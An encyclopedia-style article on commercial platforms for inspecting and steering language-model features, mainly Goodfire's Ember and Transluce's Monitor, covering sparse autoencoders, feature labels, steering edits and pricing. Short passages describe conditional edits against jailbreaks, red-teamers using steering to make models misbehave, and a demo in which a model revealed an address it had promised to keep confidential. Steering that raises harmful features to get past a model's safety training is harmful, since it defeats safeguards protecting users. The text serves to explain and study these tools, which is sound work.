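# Commercial platforms for inspecting and steering the internal features of AI models

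## What a feature is and what it takes to offer control over one

Commercial platforms for inspecting and steering AI models give outsiders access to what a language model computes between receiving a prompt and producing a reply. A user can search these computations for a concept, see where in a text the concept is active, and turn it up or down to change what the model writes. Such products date from 2024, and the best known came from Goodfire and Transluce. Goodfire, a startup, sold this access over the internet and now sells a research agent. Transluce, a nonprofit, released a steering interface and later turned to analysing model behaviour. Their methods grew out of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

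Most of these products work with *features*, patterns in a model's internal numbers that correspond to concepts people can recognise. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study by the AI company Anthropic of its own model Claude 3 Sonnet, found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, insincere praise and errors in computer code.

### From text to activations

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each with two parts. An attention block carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list for "bank" comes out differently after "river" than after "savings". Then a block of simple arithmetic units, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each token separately. Both blocks add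 their results to the token's list, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a likely one, appends it to the text and starts again.

An *activation* is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. Each token has a separate activation at every layer (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*), so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations in a model with 32 layers. In Llama 3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, each activation has about 4,000 numbers.

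None of those numbers is labeled. The obvious thing to try labeling was the *neuron*, a single unit inside an MLP that outputs one number per token. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron's simple effect, which is to add its output, multiplied by one fixed vector, to the residual stream. If each neuron stood for one concept, a company could offer customers a list of neurons and a control for each.

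### The trouble with neurons

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server). Adjusting that neuron would be useless to anyone who wanted to control only one of the four.

The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Each combination is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, which has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles. If only a few concepts are present at any one token, they seldom interfere with one another. Bricken and colleagues also showed that training can favor neurons that mix concepts even without superposition. Take a model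 with a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for one kind only, the model gets that one right and guesses among three for the rest, for an average loss (its prediction error) of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favors the mixed neuron.

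By late 2026 this view had opponents, including some at Goodfire. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B (positive and negative outputs counted separately) have one main function. The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata concedes that it depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". There is firmer support in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, where Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations in another Qwen model and its loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons are as sparse a basis as the learned features that had replaced them.

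*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the output, whereas earlier work had mostly examined what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. This is compatible with the older observations, because a neuron can make the same contribution in response to unrelated triggers. For example, one neuron adds the word "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when a prompt asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels.

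But a sparse set of neurons is still not easy to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compared 23 open models at the same 2.9 percent rise in loss and found that bigger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. The dispute is unresolved, and it came too late to affect the design of the first products, most of which assumed that the neurons had to be untangled first.

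### Sparse autoencoders

The tool for this untangling was the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Bricken and colleagues published one version in 2023, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published another that year in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to train the SAE on a large collection of activations while the language model stays frozen.

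Write $x$ for the activation and $h$ for the list of feature values. The encoder computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the activation from those values:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,h + b_{dec}$$

$W_{enc}$ has one row of learned weights per feature. Multiplying a row by the activation measures how far the activation points in that feature's direction. The bias $b_{enc}$ shifts the result up or down, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, which leaves the feature off. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction a feature adds to the rebuilt activation. The list $h$ is much longer than $x$, often by a factor of eight or more. The full set of learned directions is the *sparse dictionary* for that place in that model.

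Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second, the sparsity loss, is the sum of all the feature values multiplied by a constant $\beta$ that the researcher chooses. Without a sparsity loss, the SAE could copy activations faithfully using features as unreadable as the neurons, but if $\beta$ is too large, it discards information. The SAE could also reduce the sparsity loss without becoming sparser, by shrinking every feature value and lengthening every decoder column to match. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each column. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied each feature value in the sparsity loss by the length of its column.

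Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. For 82 percent of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3, so the features were not just copies of neurons. But about 65 percent of the features in the largest SAE never activated over a sample of ten million tokens. The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct also matters a good deal to the model's performance. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one point with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, its loss rose to that of a model with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*,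 2025).

### Labels

A trained dictionary is a set of numbered directions, each of which needs a *feature label* to make the dictionary searchable. Because there are thousands or millions of features, another language model writes the labels. The usual procedure is to run text through the model being inspected, collect passages on which a feature was active, and ask the labelling model what those passages have in common.

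A second step checks the label. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model use the label alone to predict how strongly the feature would activate on fresh text, then scored the label by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Among the first five features in one of their dictionaries, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11, which is worse than no label at all. Goodfire used an easier test for its own SAE, in which a model had to tell a passage that activated the feature from one that did not.

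These labels have two weaknesses for customers. First, they usually describe what activates a feature, but someone who wants to steer a model needs to know how changing the feature affects the output. Shu and colleagues cite work in which labels based on a feature's effect on output words were better at explaining generated text. Second, the checks on these labels measure false alarms better than misses. Templeton and colleagues showed that strong activations of several chosen features matched their labels, but had more difficulty measuring how reliably a feature activates whenever its concept is present. A user who monitors a feature labeled "medical advice" therefore cannot assume that there is no medical advice when the feature is inactive.

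### An edit, step by step

*Steering* means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output. Suppose activations have only two entries and an SAE has learned three features. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, every encoder bias is −0.5 and the decoder bias is zero. The activation at some token is $x = (4, 1)$.

| Feature label | Direction | Encoder result | Value after ReLU |
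|---|---|---|---|
| bridges | (1, 0) | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| cooking | (0, 1) | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| sarcasm | (−0.6, 0.8) | −2.4 + 0.8 − 0.5 = −2.1 | 0 |

Decoding gives 3.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (3.5, 0.5). The true activation was (4, 1), so the SAE missed (0.5, 0.5). The software sets aside this remainder, called the error term.

If a user now raises "sarcasm" from 0 to 5 and leaves the other two features unchanged, the decoder adds 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−3, 4) to its earlier output and produces (0.5, 4.5). Adding back the error term gives the new activation, (1, 5), which replaces (4, 1) in the residual stream. The remaining layers then run as usual.

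Adding back the error means that an edit of size zero leaves the model unchanged, which is why Templeton and colleagues, and later Goodfire, built their steering this way. However, users can't edit whatever the dictionary missed. The sum is the same as adding (−3, 4) to the original activation. Once someone has chosen a feature and an amount, the edit is plain vector addition, and the SAE's contribution is to supply the direction and a name for it.

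Templeton and colleagues held the chosen feature at a fixed value at every token, usually between −10 and 10 times its highest observed value in ordinary text. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature held at ten times its maximum, the assistant described itself as the bridge. When features were held at around a hundred times their maximum, the output was typically nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

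### The alternatives

Companies offering control over features had to compete with cheaper methods that customers already knew. *Prompting* puts an instruction, such as "answer briefly and never quote a price", in the model's input. *Fine-tuning* continues the model's training on examples of the wanted behaviour, which changes its weights, the learned numbers that define the model. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a model's activations or features to detect some property of the text, such as whether it contains personal data, without changing the output. An *LLM judge* is a second language model that checks or grades the first one's output.

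Prompts and judges work on text, so customers can use them with any model they can reach. A probe needs activations and labelled examples, so its builder must know beforehand what to look for. A dictionary has an advantage here because it finds concepts that nobody thought to specify. Templeton and colleagues expected features to be valuable mainly for this reason, and acknowledged that, with enough examples, other ways of building a steering vector might work as well or better.

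### What a provider needs

The first requirement is the weights. Without them nobody can read an activation, let alone replace one.

Next, the provider needs a large store of activations. It runs a large body of text through the model, saves the activations from the chosen layer, shuffles them and feeds them to the SAE. Shu and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope used 4 billion tokens of text for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 16 billion for one with a million. At the width of Llama 3.1-8B and two bytes per number, the activations for 4 billion tokens would fill about 33 terabytes for a single layer. The choice of text also determines which features end up in the catalogue. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lack good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have them.

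The provider must then train the dictionary and pay for the labels. Each dictionary works at only one place in one model, and it typically has more parameters than the model has at that layer. When a better model comes out, the provider must redo most of this work.

Finally, the provider needs its own inference code, the software that runs the model for users. Ordinary serving software takes text and returns text. For every token, a steering service must also stop at the right layer, encode, apply the customer's edits, decode, restore the error term and continue. Goodfire and others sold this as a *hosted API*, a service that runs the model on the provider's machines and takes requests over the internet, so customers needed none of the equipment.

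For the most capable closed models, only the owner could meet the first requirement. Anthropic could study Claude 3 Sonnet because it had the weights, though it withheld the model's size and left the units off some of its plots. An outside company with an ordinary account could only send Claude a prompt and read the reply, which is enough for prompting or for an LLM judge but not for an SAE. Outside companies therefore had to use *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download. Goodfire's first public preview, in September 2024, ran on one of these, Llama-3-8B. The same restriction affects research. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026) complained about Goodfire's neuron results that outsiders have no idea whether such techniques apply to the labs' own models, whose designs are not public.

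## Goodfire's steering preview and the Ember API, 2024 to 2025

In May 2024, the same week that Templeton and colleagues published their features for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic turned up the model's Golden Gate Bridge feature and put the edited version on its website. For 24 hours, anyone could click a bridge icon to chat with it. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* gives some typical replies. Asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When the blogger Willison (2024) asked for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Anthropic stressed that it had changed only the model's activations, without telling the model to pretend or training it on new examples.

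This model was unsuitable for deployment because it mentioned the bridge even when it was irrelevant. Templeton and colleagues had also tried edits that were more relevant to developers. One feature responded to many kinds of errors in computer code. When they set it to three times its maximum activation, Claude printed an error message for a program that worked. When they set it to minus five times its maximum and gave Claude a program with a misspelled variable, Claude printed the output the program would have produced without the typo.

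Goodfire's first product let users choose features and their settings, while the demonstration had offered only one feature at one setting. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded the company in June 2024, according to Contrary Research, which profiles startups for investors. McGrath had earlier co-founded the interpretability team at DeepMind, Google's AI lab.

### The September 2024 preview

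The preview, released on 25 September 2024, was a chat window connected to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the version of Llama-3-8B that Meta had trained for conversation. Users could see which features had contributed to a reply, change them and get a new reply.

The SAE read and edited the residual stream at layer 19 of the model's 32 layers. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) describes a conservative design, with the ReLU encoder and simple sparsity loss that Anthropic had used. The team chose this design because newer ones, though better on some measures, appeared to have features that were active very often, and investigating this would have delayed the release.

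McGrath and colleagues experimented more with the training text. SAEs trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, produced the best features for steering. SAEs trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, also had interesting features, but these did not carry over as well to chat. The team suspected that the format was responsible. Chat software marks the start and end of each turn with special tokens, and the model seems to store information about the coming reply there, such as its style. Web pages have no such tokens, so an SAE trained on web pages gets no examples of those activations.

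Training on a mixture of chat, instructions and web text produced a more varied dictionary, but far more of its features were dead or almost never active. Many of the rest were readable but seemed to the team to be worse for steering, though they did not measure this. They guessed that a feature becomes readable before it becomes good to steer with, perhaps because the encoder trains faster than the decoder, which supplies the direction for an edit. If so, using more varied text without using more of it leaves each feature with fewer examples and a direction that is not fully trained.

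Many of the most influential features activated on special tokens or punctuation. Claude, which wrote the features' labels, usually described these features as being about the token itself and missed whatever information the model had stored there. The features that most affected a reply therefore tended to have the least helpful labels, and users would have trouble finding them by name.

Gradients offered a way to find features without relying on names. For a chosen token in the reply, the software computed

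$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attrib}} = \pi(\tau_t \mid \tau_{<t}) - \bar{\pi}$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the chosen token, $\tau_{<t}$ is all the text before it, $\pi$ is the token's logit (the raw score that the model gives it) and $\bar{\pi}$ is the average logit over the whole vocabulary. The gradient of this quantity with respect to a feature's value is the rate at which it would change if the feature became slightly stronger. Because the decoder adds the feature's direction $d_i$ to the activation, the gradient for feature $i$ at token position $s$ is

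$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attrib}}}{\partial h_{s,i}} = d_i \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attrib}}}{\partial x_s}$$

which is large when the feature points in a direction that favours the chosen token. The software added up the gradients for each feature over all positions and showed the user the features with the highest totals. McGrath and colleagues had also tried taking the largest value at any position and showing the positions separately, and found both much less reliable.

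The ranking differentiated the token's logit rather than its log probability because a feature can raise the log probability either by promoting the token or by suppressing other tokens, and a list that mixed the two kinds confused people. Some features raise the logits of nearly all tokens at once, which hardly changes what the model writes. Subtracting the average logit kept these features off the list. The ranking was still limited because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and users made large changes.

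Goodfire let users set a feature to any value between $-h_{\max}$ and $h_{\max}$, where $h_{\max}$ was the feature's highest value in the text used for labelling. Templeton and colleagues had usually worked within a range ten times as wide. A negative setting subtracts the feature's direction from the activation, which McGrath and colleagues called blocking. The encoder itself could never produce a negative value.

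Steering some features worked reliably, while steering others that looked very similar had little or no effect. McGrath and colleagues proposed that the model builds some concepts over several layers, so an edit at layer 19 changes only the part built by then, and later layers add the rest as usual.

They also found it easier to add a behaviour than to remove one. Turning up a single feature normally worked, but suppressing a behaviour often took negative settings on several features. One cause may be duplicate features, which they called echoes. Under the sparsity loss, two features at strength ½ incur the same penalty as one at strength 1, so the loss doesn't push training to merge them. Blocking one echo leaves the other active. They thought self-repair, in which later layers restore what an edit has removed, could also explain the difference. This difference is awkward for a company selling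 control over models, because businesses often want to stop a chatbot from doing something.

### Finding a feature in Ember

After the preview, Goodfire ran a closed beta and then released Ember on 23 December 2024, calling it the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability. Customers called Ember from short Python programs. It served two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, until Goodfire withdrew it in 2026. According to Goodfire's model card, the 70B model's SAE worked at layer 50 and had an average of 121 active features per token.

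The documentation repeatedly uses the example of making a chatbot talk like a pirate only when the conversation turns to whales. This task requires almost every call in the API, and Goodfire published some of the real outputs.

A customer began with a search. The `search` call compares a phrase with the feature labels by meaning and returns the closest matches, ten by default. In Goodfire's *Advanced Functionality*, a tutorial from the beta that ran on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a search for "whales" returned "Whales and their characteristics". A search for "talk like a pirate" returned five features:

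- "The model should roleplay as a pirate"
- "Pirate-related language and themes"
- "Pirate characters and themes in fiction and role-playing games"
- "Mentions of rum, especially in pirate or cocktail contexts"
- "The model's turn to speak while roleplaying as an expert"

Only the first describes the wanted behaviour. The next three describe texts in which pirates or rum appear, and someone choosing among them had to guess which would make the model *speak* like a pirate. Two more calls helped users explore such a list. `rerank` sorted features by their relevance to a second phrase, and `neighbors` found features with similar decoder directions, whatever their labels. The neighbours of a whale feature included coral reefs, elephants, naval warfare, seafood restaurants and, less obviously related, "The model begins providing substantive information".

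Contrastive search starts from examples instead of a phrase. Goodfire's *Accessing Features* describes the `contrast` call, which takes two sets of conversations from the customer and returns the features that best separate them, with one group for each set. Contrary Research adds that the conversations are paired in order, so the first in one set is compared with the first in the other, and that customers could then use `rerank` to keep the features that matched a description of what they wanted.

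The quality of the result depends on the pairs. In Goodfire's sample code, each set has one conversation. Both conversations open with the same greeting, but the reply is ordinary in one and in pirate dialect in the other. The code names the two resulting groups "formal" and "informal", although a single pair cannot separate informality from pirate dialect. A customer would need pairs that differ in the intended quality and as little else as possible, which is the same kind of work as preparing examples for a probe.

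Auto Steer did all of this from a sentence. The customer typed "talk like a pirate", and the software went through four steps, which Goodfire's *Auto Steer* lists:

1. It generated examples of text with and without the behaviour.
2. It looked for the features that distinguished the two groups.
3. It chose a value for each of those features.
4. It returned the features and values as a set of edits, ready to apply.

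This was contrastive search with machine-written examples, and it also chose the feature strengths, which contrastive search left to the customer. Goodfire introduced it because finding the right features and strengths was hard in a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B. The company advised customers to describe the behaviour specifically and to test the edits before relying on them.

### Changing the model

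Ember called an edited model a *variant*. A variant consisted of the name of a base model and a list of edits, with no new weights. A customer could save the edits as a small text file, reload them or clear them. Variants also worked with the Python library that OpenAI provides for its own models. A developer who already used that library only had to change the web address and attach the edits to each request.

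The basic call is `variant.set(feature, value)`, with values typically between −1 and 1, according to Goodfire's reference for variants. The scale presumably continues the preview's, with 1 as the highest value observed. During the beta, the call had two modes. Pinning held the feature at a fixed value, as Templeton and colleagues had done. Nudging, the default, was supposed to amplify the feature where it was already present, but it probably raised the feature where it was absent too. In Goodfire's tutorial, a model with a pirate feature nudged by 0.6 answers "Hello. How are you?" with "Ahoy matey!", though nothing in the greeting concerns pirates.

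For the launch, Goodfire tested the pirate edit at a range of strengths. It asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy and had Claude rate each reply from 0 to 100 on whether it was coherent and sounded like a pirate. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes the replies:

| Strength | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech |
| about 0.5 | The style changes completely, and Claude's rating jumps |
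| 0.6 | Most facts are right, but the size of the galaxy is wrong |
| 1.0 | Many facts are wrong, with magnitudes in nautical units such as knots |
| 1.4 | Every factual claim is wrong, and Claude's rating is still high |

The usable range was narrow. The first error had appeared by 0.6, just above the setting where the style changed. This is an *off-target effect*, an unwanted change caused by an intervention meant to change something else. Goodfire did not know how the edit damaged the model's recall of facts. The last row shows that a judge checking only for coherence and pirate style would approve an answer in which nothing is true. One question and one feature are limited evidence, though the company had every reason to show the edit at its best.

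Setting a feature to a negative value was meant to remove what it represented. Contrary Research describes a Goodfire notebook for removing knowledge of celebrities, which searched for celebrity features and set several of them below zero. The edited model then described Brad Pitt as "a human who designs and creates things". The answer no longer included his biography, but it gave a vague and misleading description instead of "I don't know". A single edit like this also cannot show whether the knowledge is gone or just inaccessible for that question.

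### Edits that depend on the conversation

So far the chatbot talks like a pirate all the time. To restrict this to whales, the customer makes the edit conditional:

```python
variant.set_when(whale > 0.75, {pirate: 0.4})
```

When the whale feature rises above 0.75 in the prompt or reply, the software turns the pirate feature up to 0.4. The beta version worked as intended in Goodfire's example. The model gave an ordinary answer to a question about squids and began its answer about whales with "Whales, matey!" Customers could also compare one feature with another and join conditions with "and" and "or". `AutoConditional` wrote the condition from a description, much as Auto Steer wrote edits.

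Conditional edits were Ember's main addition to the approach used in Golden Gate Claude, whose edit applied in every conversation. They let a customer leave the model unchanged in most conversations, which would limit any damage to the cases that needed the edit. Goodfire was most interested in using them against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. One edit detected the pattern of a jailbreak and strengthened a feature for refusing requests.

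Customers had to choose the threshold themselves. Goodfire's examples, which cover more than one model, use thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.75 for whales, and Goodfire advised customers to test conditions thoroughly. A condition also fails whenever its feature doesn't activate on the concept it is meant to detect. For the pirate chatbot, that only means a missed joke, but a model facing a jailbreak gets no help in refusing.

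The abort rule, `abort_when`, used the same conditions to stop generation. Goodfire's example stops the reply when whale content is too strong and raises an error that the customer's program can catch. A chatbot could therefore also use the rule to look things up only when needed. Contrary Research describes a notebook in which a feature for the Coca-Cola brand stopped the reply, the program fetched information about the company and added it to the instructions, and the model continued from where it had stopped.

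A third call, `handle_when`, ran a function supplied by the customer. Bissell (2025), a member of Goodfire's staff, demonstrated something similar in the conference talk *Why you should care about AI interpretability*. The model was asked which drinks go well with pizza. When its reply reached soft drinks, a beverage feature activated, the program inserted an instruction to recommend Coca-Cola, and the rest of the reply did so. Bissell guessed that the model would otherwise have suggested cola in general, but did not test this. An ordinary prompt to recommend Coca-Cola whenever drinks came up might well have had the same effect, although it could not have added the instruction partway through the reply.

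### Reading the model

The remaining calls did not change the model's behavior. `inspect` takes a conversation and lists the features active in the whole text or at one token. In Goodfire's sample, a user asks about pirates and whales and the assistant replies that both are cool. The customer of the pirate chatbot could use the call to check that the whale feature activates, and how strongly, before choosing a threshold.

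By default, the software ranked features by the number of tokens on which they were active, which favoured features for grammar and format. Ranking by highest activation was better for finding a concept that appeared strongly but only once, such as a single mention of whales in a long conversation. The call could also rank features by their mean or summed activation.

Bissell's talk has a good example of using feature inspection for debugging. Bissell gave a Llama model an email address and told it never to reveal the address. The model agreed, but gave out the address when Bissell asked for it. Selecting the word "confidential" in the model's promise brought up features for professionalism, taking things seriously and discussion of sensitive information. When the last feature was raised by about 60 percent, the model refused to give out the address. This gives developers something to try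 besides rewording the instruction. But it was one refusal in a live demonstration, and it did not show whether the same edit would make the model refuse harmless requests.

`activations` exported the raw feature values as a table, with a row for each token and a column for each feature, nearly all of them zero. Customers could train classifiers on this table. Goodfire used it to classify the sentiment of financial news with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests of whether a feature is above some value. The tree used three features, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", and was 75 percent accurate. A person can read such a classifier in a minute and see what it relies on. Whether 75 percent is good depends on what a plain probe or a prompt would have scored on the same articles.

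Goodfire also found that steering works better with smaller, sparser SAEs near the middle of the model, while classification is likely to benefit from larger ones near the beginning or end. Ember used one SAE per model for both, and Goodfire chose that SAE's training data with interventions in mind.

### Prices, filters and first users

During the closed beta Goodfire charged $0.18 per million tokens for the 8B model and $0.88 for the 70B, according to its *Trial Pricing*. It charged only for input tokens when a customer inspected a message. Contrary Research gives later prices of $0.35 and $1.90, about twice as much, and a limit of 50,000 tokens per minute for each organisation. At that limit, a customer using the 70B model around the clock would have paid about $4,100 a month. Goodfire may have raised the limit for large customers, but on standard terms it could not have earned much from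 any one of them through the API. Auto Steer was limited to 30 requests per minute, against 1,000 for search, probably because search only looks through stored labels, while Auto Steer writes examples and runs them through the model.

Goodfire also removed customers' access to features for dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, because a control for a harmful behaviour can increase it as easily as reduce it. Safety researchers could apply for access to these features. In total, Goodfire removed about 30 percent of the features for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. Both figures include dead features, so the harmful share was smaller. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which the SAE had learned from the chat data. Goodfire also filtered what users typed and what the models wrote.

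This filter made it harder to use Ember to detect explicit material, even though the documentation showed a similar use. Its example for the abort rule searches for "inappropriate content" and stops the reply when the feature is strong. Unless Goodfire granted an exception, customers could use only the features that the filter had left.

The first users Goodfire named were Rakuten, a Japanese internet company; Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour; and Haize Labs, a red-teaming company that used feature steering to look for ways to make models misbehave. Goodfire described its early partners' work only in general terms. Some activated features to raise a model's scores on safety benchmarks, some studied how a model handles personal information (which became Rakuten's main use), and some looked for new knowledge inside scientific models.

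### Paint with Ember

By April 2025 Goodfire was using the name Ember for a platform that covered many kinds of models, and described the Llama API as an early application of it. In May it released Paint with Ember, a free tool that applied the same method to pictures. Users painted concepts onto a canvas, and an image model filled in the scene.

The model was Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo, which can produce a picture in one to four steps, fast enough to respond as the user paints. At the layer Goodfire chose, the model settles the overall composition of the image and divides it into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. Each patch has its own activation, as each token does in a language model. Goodfire's SAE had 10,240 features and kept an average of ten active per patch. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* describes features such as the Oval Office, Munch's "The Scream",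 hugging and "squaring up to fight".

A single image can have hundreds of active features, which is too many to paint with. A cat's head, for instance, had no feature of its own, only features for eyes, fur, close-up faces and so on. Goodfire therefore grouped features with non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard method that approximates one large table as the product of two smaller ones:

$$F \approx S\,B$$

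$F$ holds the value of every feature in every patch, so it has 256 rows and 10,240 columns. $S$ has 256 rows and one column for each group, and records how strongly each group is present in each patch. $B$ records which features make up each group. No entry in $S$ or $B$ can be negative, so the method can only build an image by adding groups together, and the groups tend to match things a person would point to. With three groups, the method separated one picture into a galloping horse, a grassy field and background trees. Three to eight groups usually worked best.

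Every tool edited one of these two tables. Painting a horse in a corner of the image raised the horse's values in $S$ for those patches, dragging the horse moved the values, and erasing it set them to zero. Adjusting a concept itself changed $B$. In Bissell's demonstration, painting "opening its mouth" onto a lion made it roar, and the strength setting controlled how wide its mouth opened. Removing the mane and adjusting a few other features made the lion look more like a tiger.

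To label the image model's features, Goodfire had the model draw each one three times with no prompt, from different random starting points, and asked Claude to describe the results. The labels therefore described a feature's effect on the output, which the labels for Llama's features mostly did not. Labels were often meaningless or misleading for features with no appearance of their own, such as one that was active only in the four corners of an image.

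When a text prompt conflicted with what the user had painted, the results were hard to predict. After testing the tool with users, Goodfire limited the prompt to the style of the picture.

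## Transluce's Monitor and its turn to analysing behaviour, 2024 to 2026

Transluce launched on 23 October 2024, two months before Goodfire opened Ember, and released a public interface called Monitor the same day. Monitor did much the same thing as Ember, but without an SAE. It showed users which neurons were involved in a reply from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and let them change those neurons. Transluce's co-founders are Jacob Steinhardt, who runs an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, whose earlier work used AI agents to interpret models. At the launch, Transluce argued that companies building AI cannot be the main judges of its safety, because this conflicts with their commercial priorities. It said that outsiders would need open tools, and that AI would have to do a good part of the interpretability work because the work took so much human labour.

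Monitor covered all 458,752 neurons in the model, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers, whereas Goodfire's SAE read and edited a single layer. Transluce had to describe the neurons before anyone could search them.

### A description for every neuron

In this model, each neuron computes its output from two learned sets of weights:

$$\phi_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_i^1 \cdot z)\,(w_i^2 \cdot z)$$

Here $z$ is the list of numbers that enters the MLP, and SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. Because the second factor can be negative, a neuron can have strong positive or negative outputs, and the two can correspond to different content. For example, one neuron had its most negative outputs on passages about the Pacific Northwest and its most positive on phrases such as "east coast". *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes every neuron's positive and negative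 outputs separately, which makes more than 900,000 descriptions.

They followed the usual labelling procedure, except that the labelling model, which they called the explainer, wrote many descriptions for each neuron. For each description, they gave it a different set of 10 to 20 excerpts from chats and web pages on which the neuron's output was most extreme.

A second model, the simulator, then scored the candidates much as Cunningham and colleagues had scored their labels, by how well each one predicted the neuron's outputs on new excerpts. The candidate with the highest score won. Four of the candidates for one neuron in the last layer show why it helped to have several:

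| Candidate description | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Stability, reliability or the quality of something | 0.08 |
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

The neuron responds to the letters "ab" inside words in several languages. If the explainer had made only one attempt, it could easily have described this as a neuron for stability, and a user searching for that concept would have found the neuron.

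Choi and colleagues improved the explainer by training GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. They used the trained model to write the descriptions in the database, keeping the best of 25 attempts for each one. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on some of the results. It scored slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini but ran more slowly on their hardware, so they released GPT-4o-mini's descriptions. The whole database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

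Four people tried the task to provide a human comparison, and the highest scorer, one of the authors, described 100 randomly chosen neurons. This annotator saw the same excerpts as the explainer and could check drafts against the simulator. On fresh excerpts, the machine's descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human's 0.55, and the machine's scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons.

That comparison was biased towards the machine's descriptions, because Choi and colleagues had trained the simulator on descriptions much like the ones it was scoring. When they repeated the test with a larger Llama model that had no such training, the scores fell to 0.38 and 0.34, and the machine's descriptions scored higher on 65 neurons. The machine also had 25 attempts per neuron, while the annotator averaged three. The automatic descriptions seem to have been about as good as a careful person's, with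 a tiny fraction of the labour. But both tests relied mostly on excerpts where the neuron was highly active, and neither measured how the neuron affected the model's output.

Choi and colleagues saw no need to train an SAE first. They argued that neuron descriptions were already useful for understanding the model and avoided that extra work. Transluce kept to this view. It also produced the paper by Arora and colleagues on the sparsity of neurons.

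### Using Monitor

A session started with an ordinary chat. The user could then ask which neurons were involved, and Monitor ranked them by how active they were or by how much they influenced a chosen token. The second ranking had the same purpose as the gradient ranking in Goodfire's preview. Since a long list of neurons is hard to read even with good descriptions, an AI assistant grouped the neurons by theme. To steer the model, the user typed a concept, and Monitor looked for neurons with matching descriptions and changed them together.

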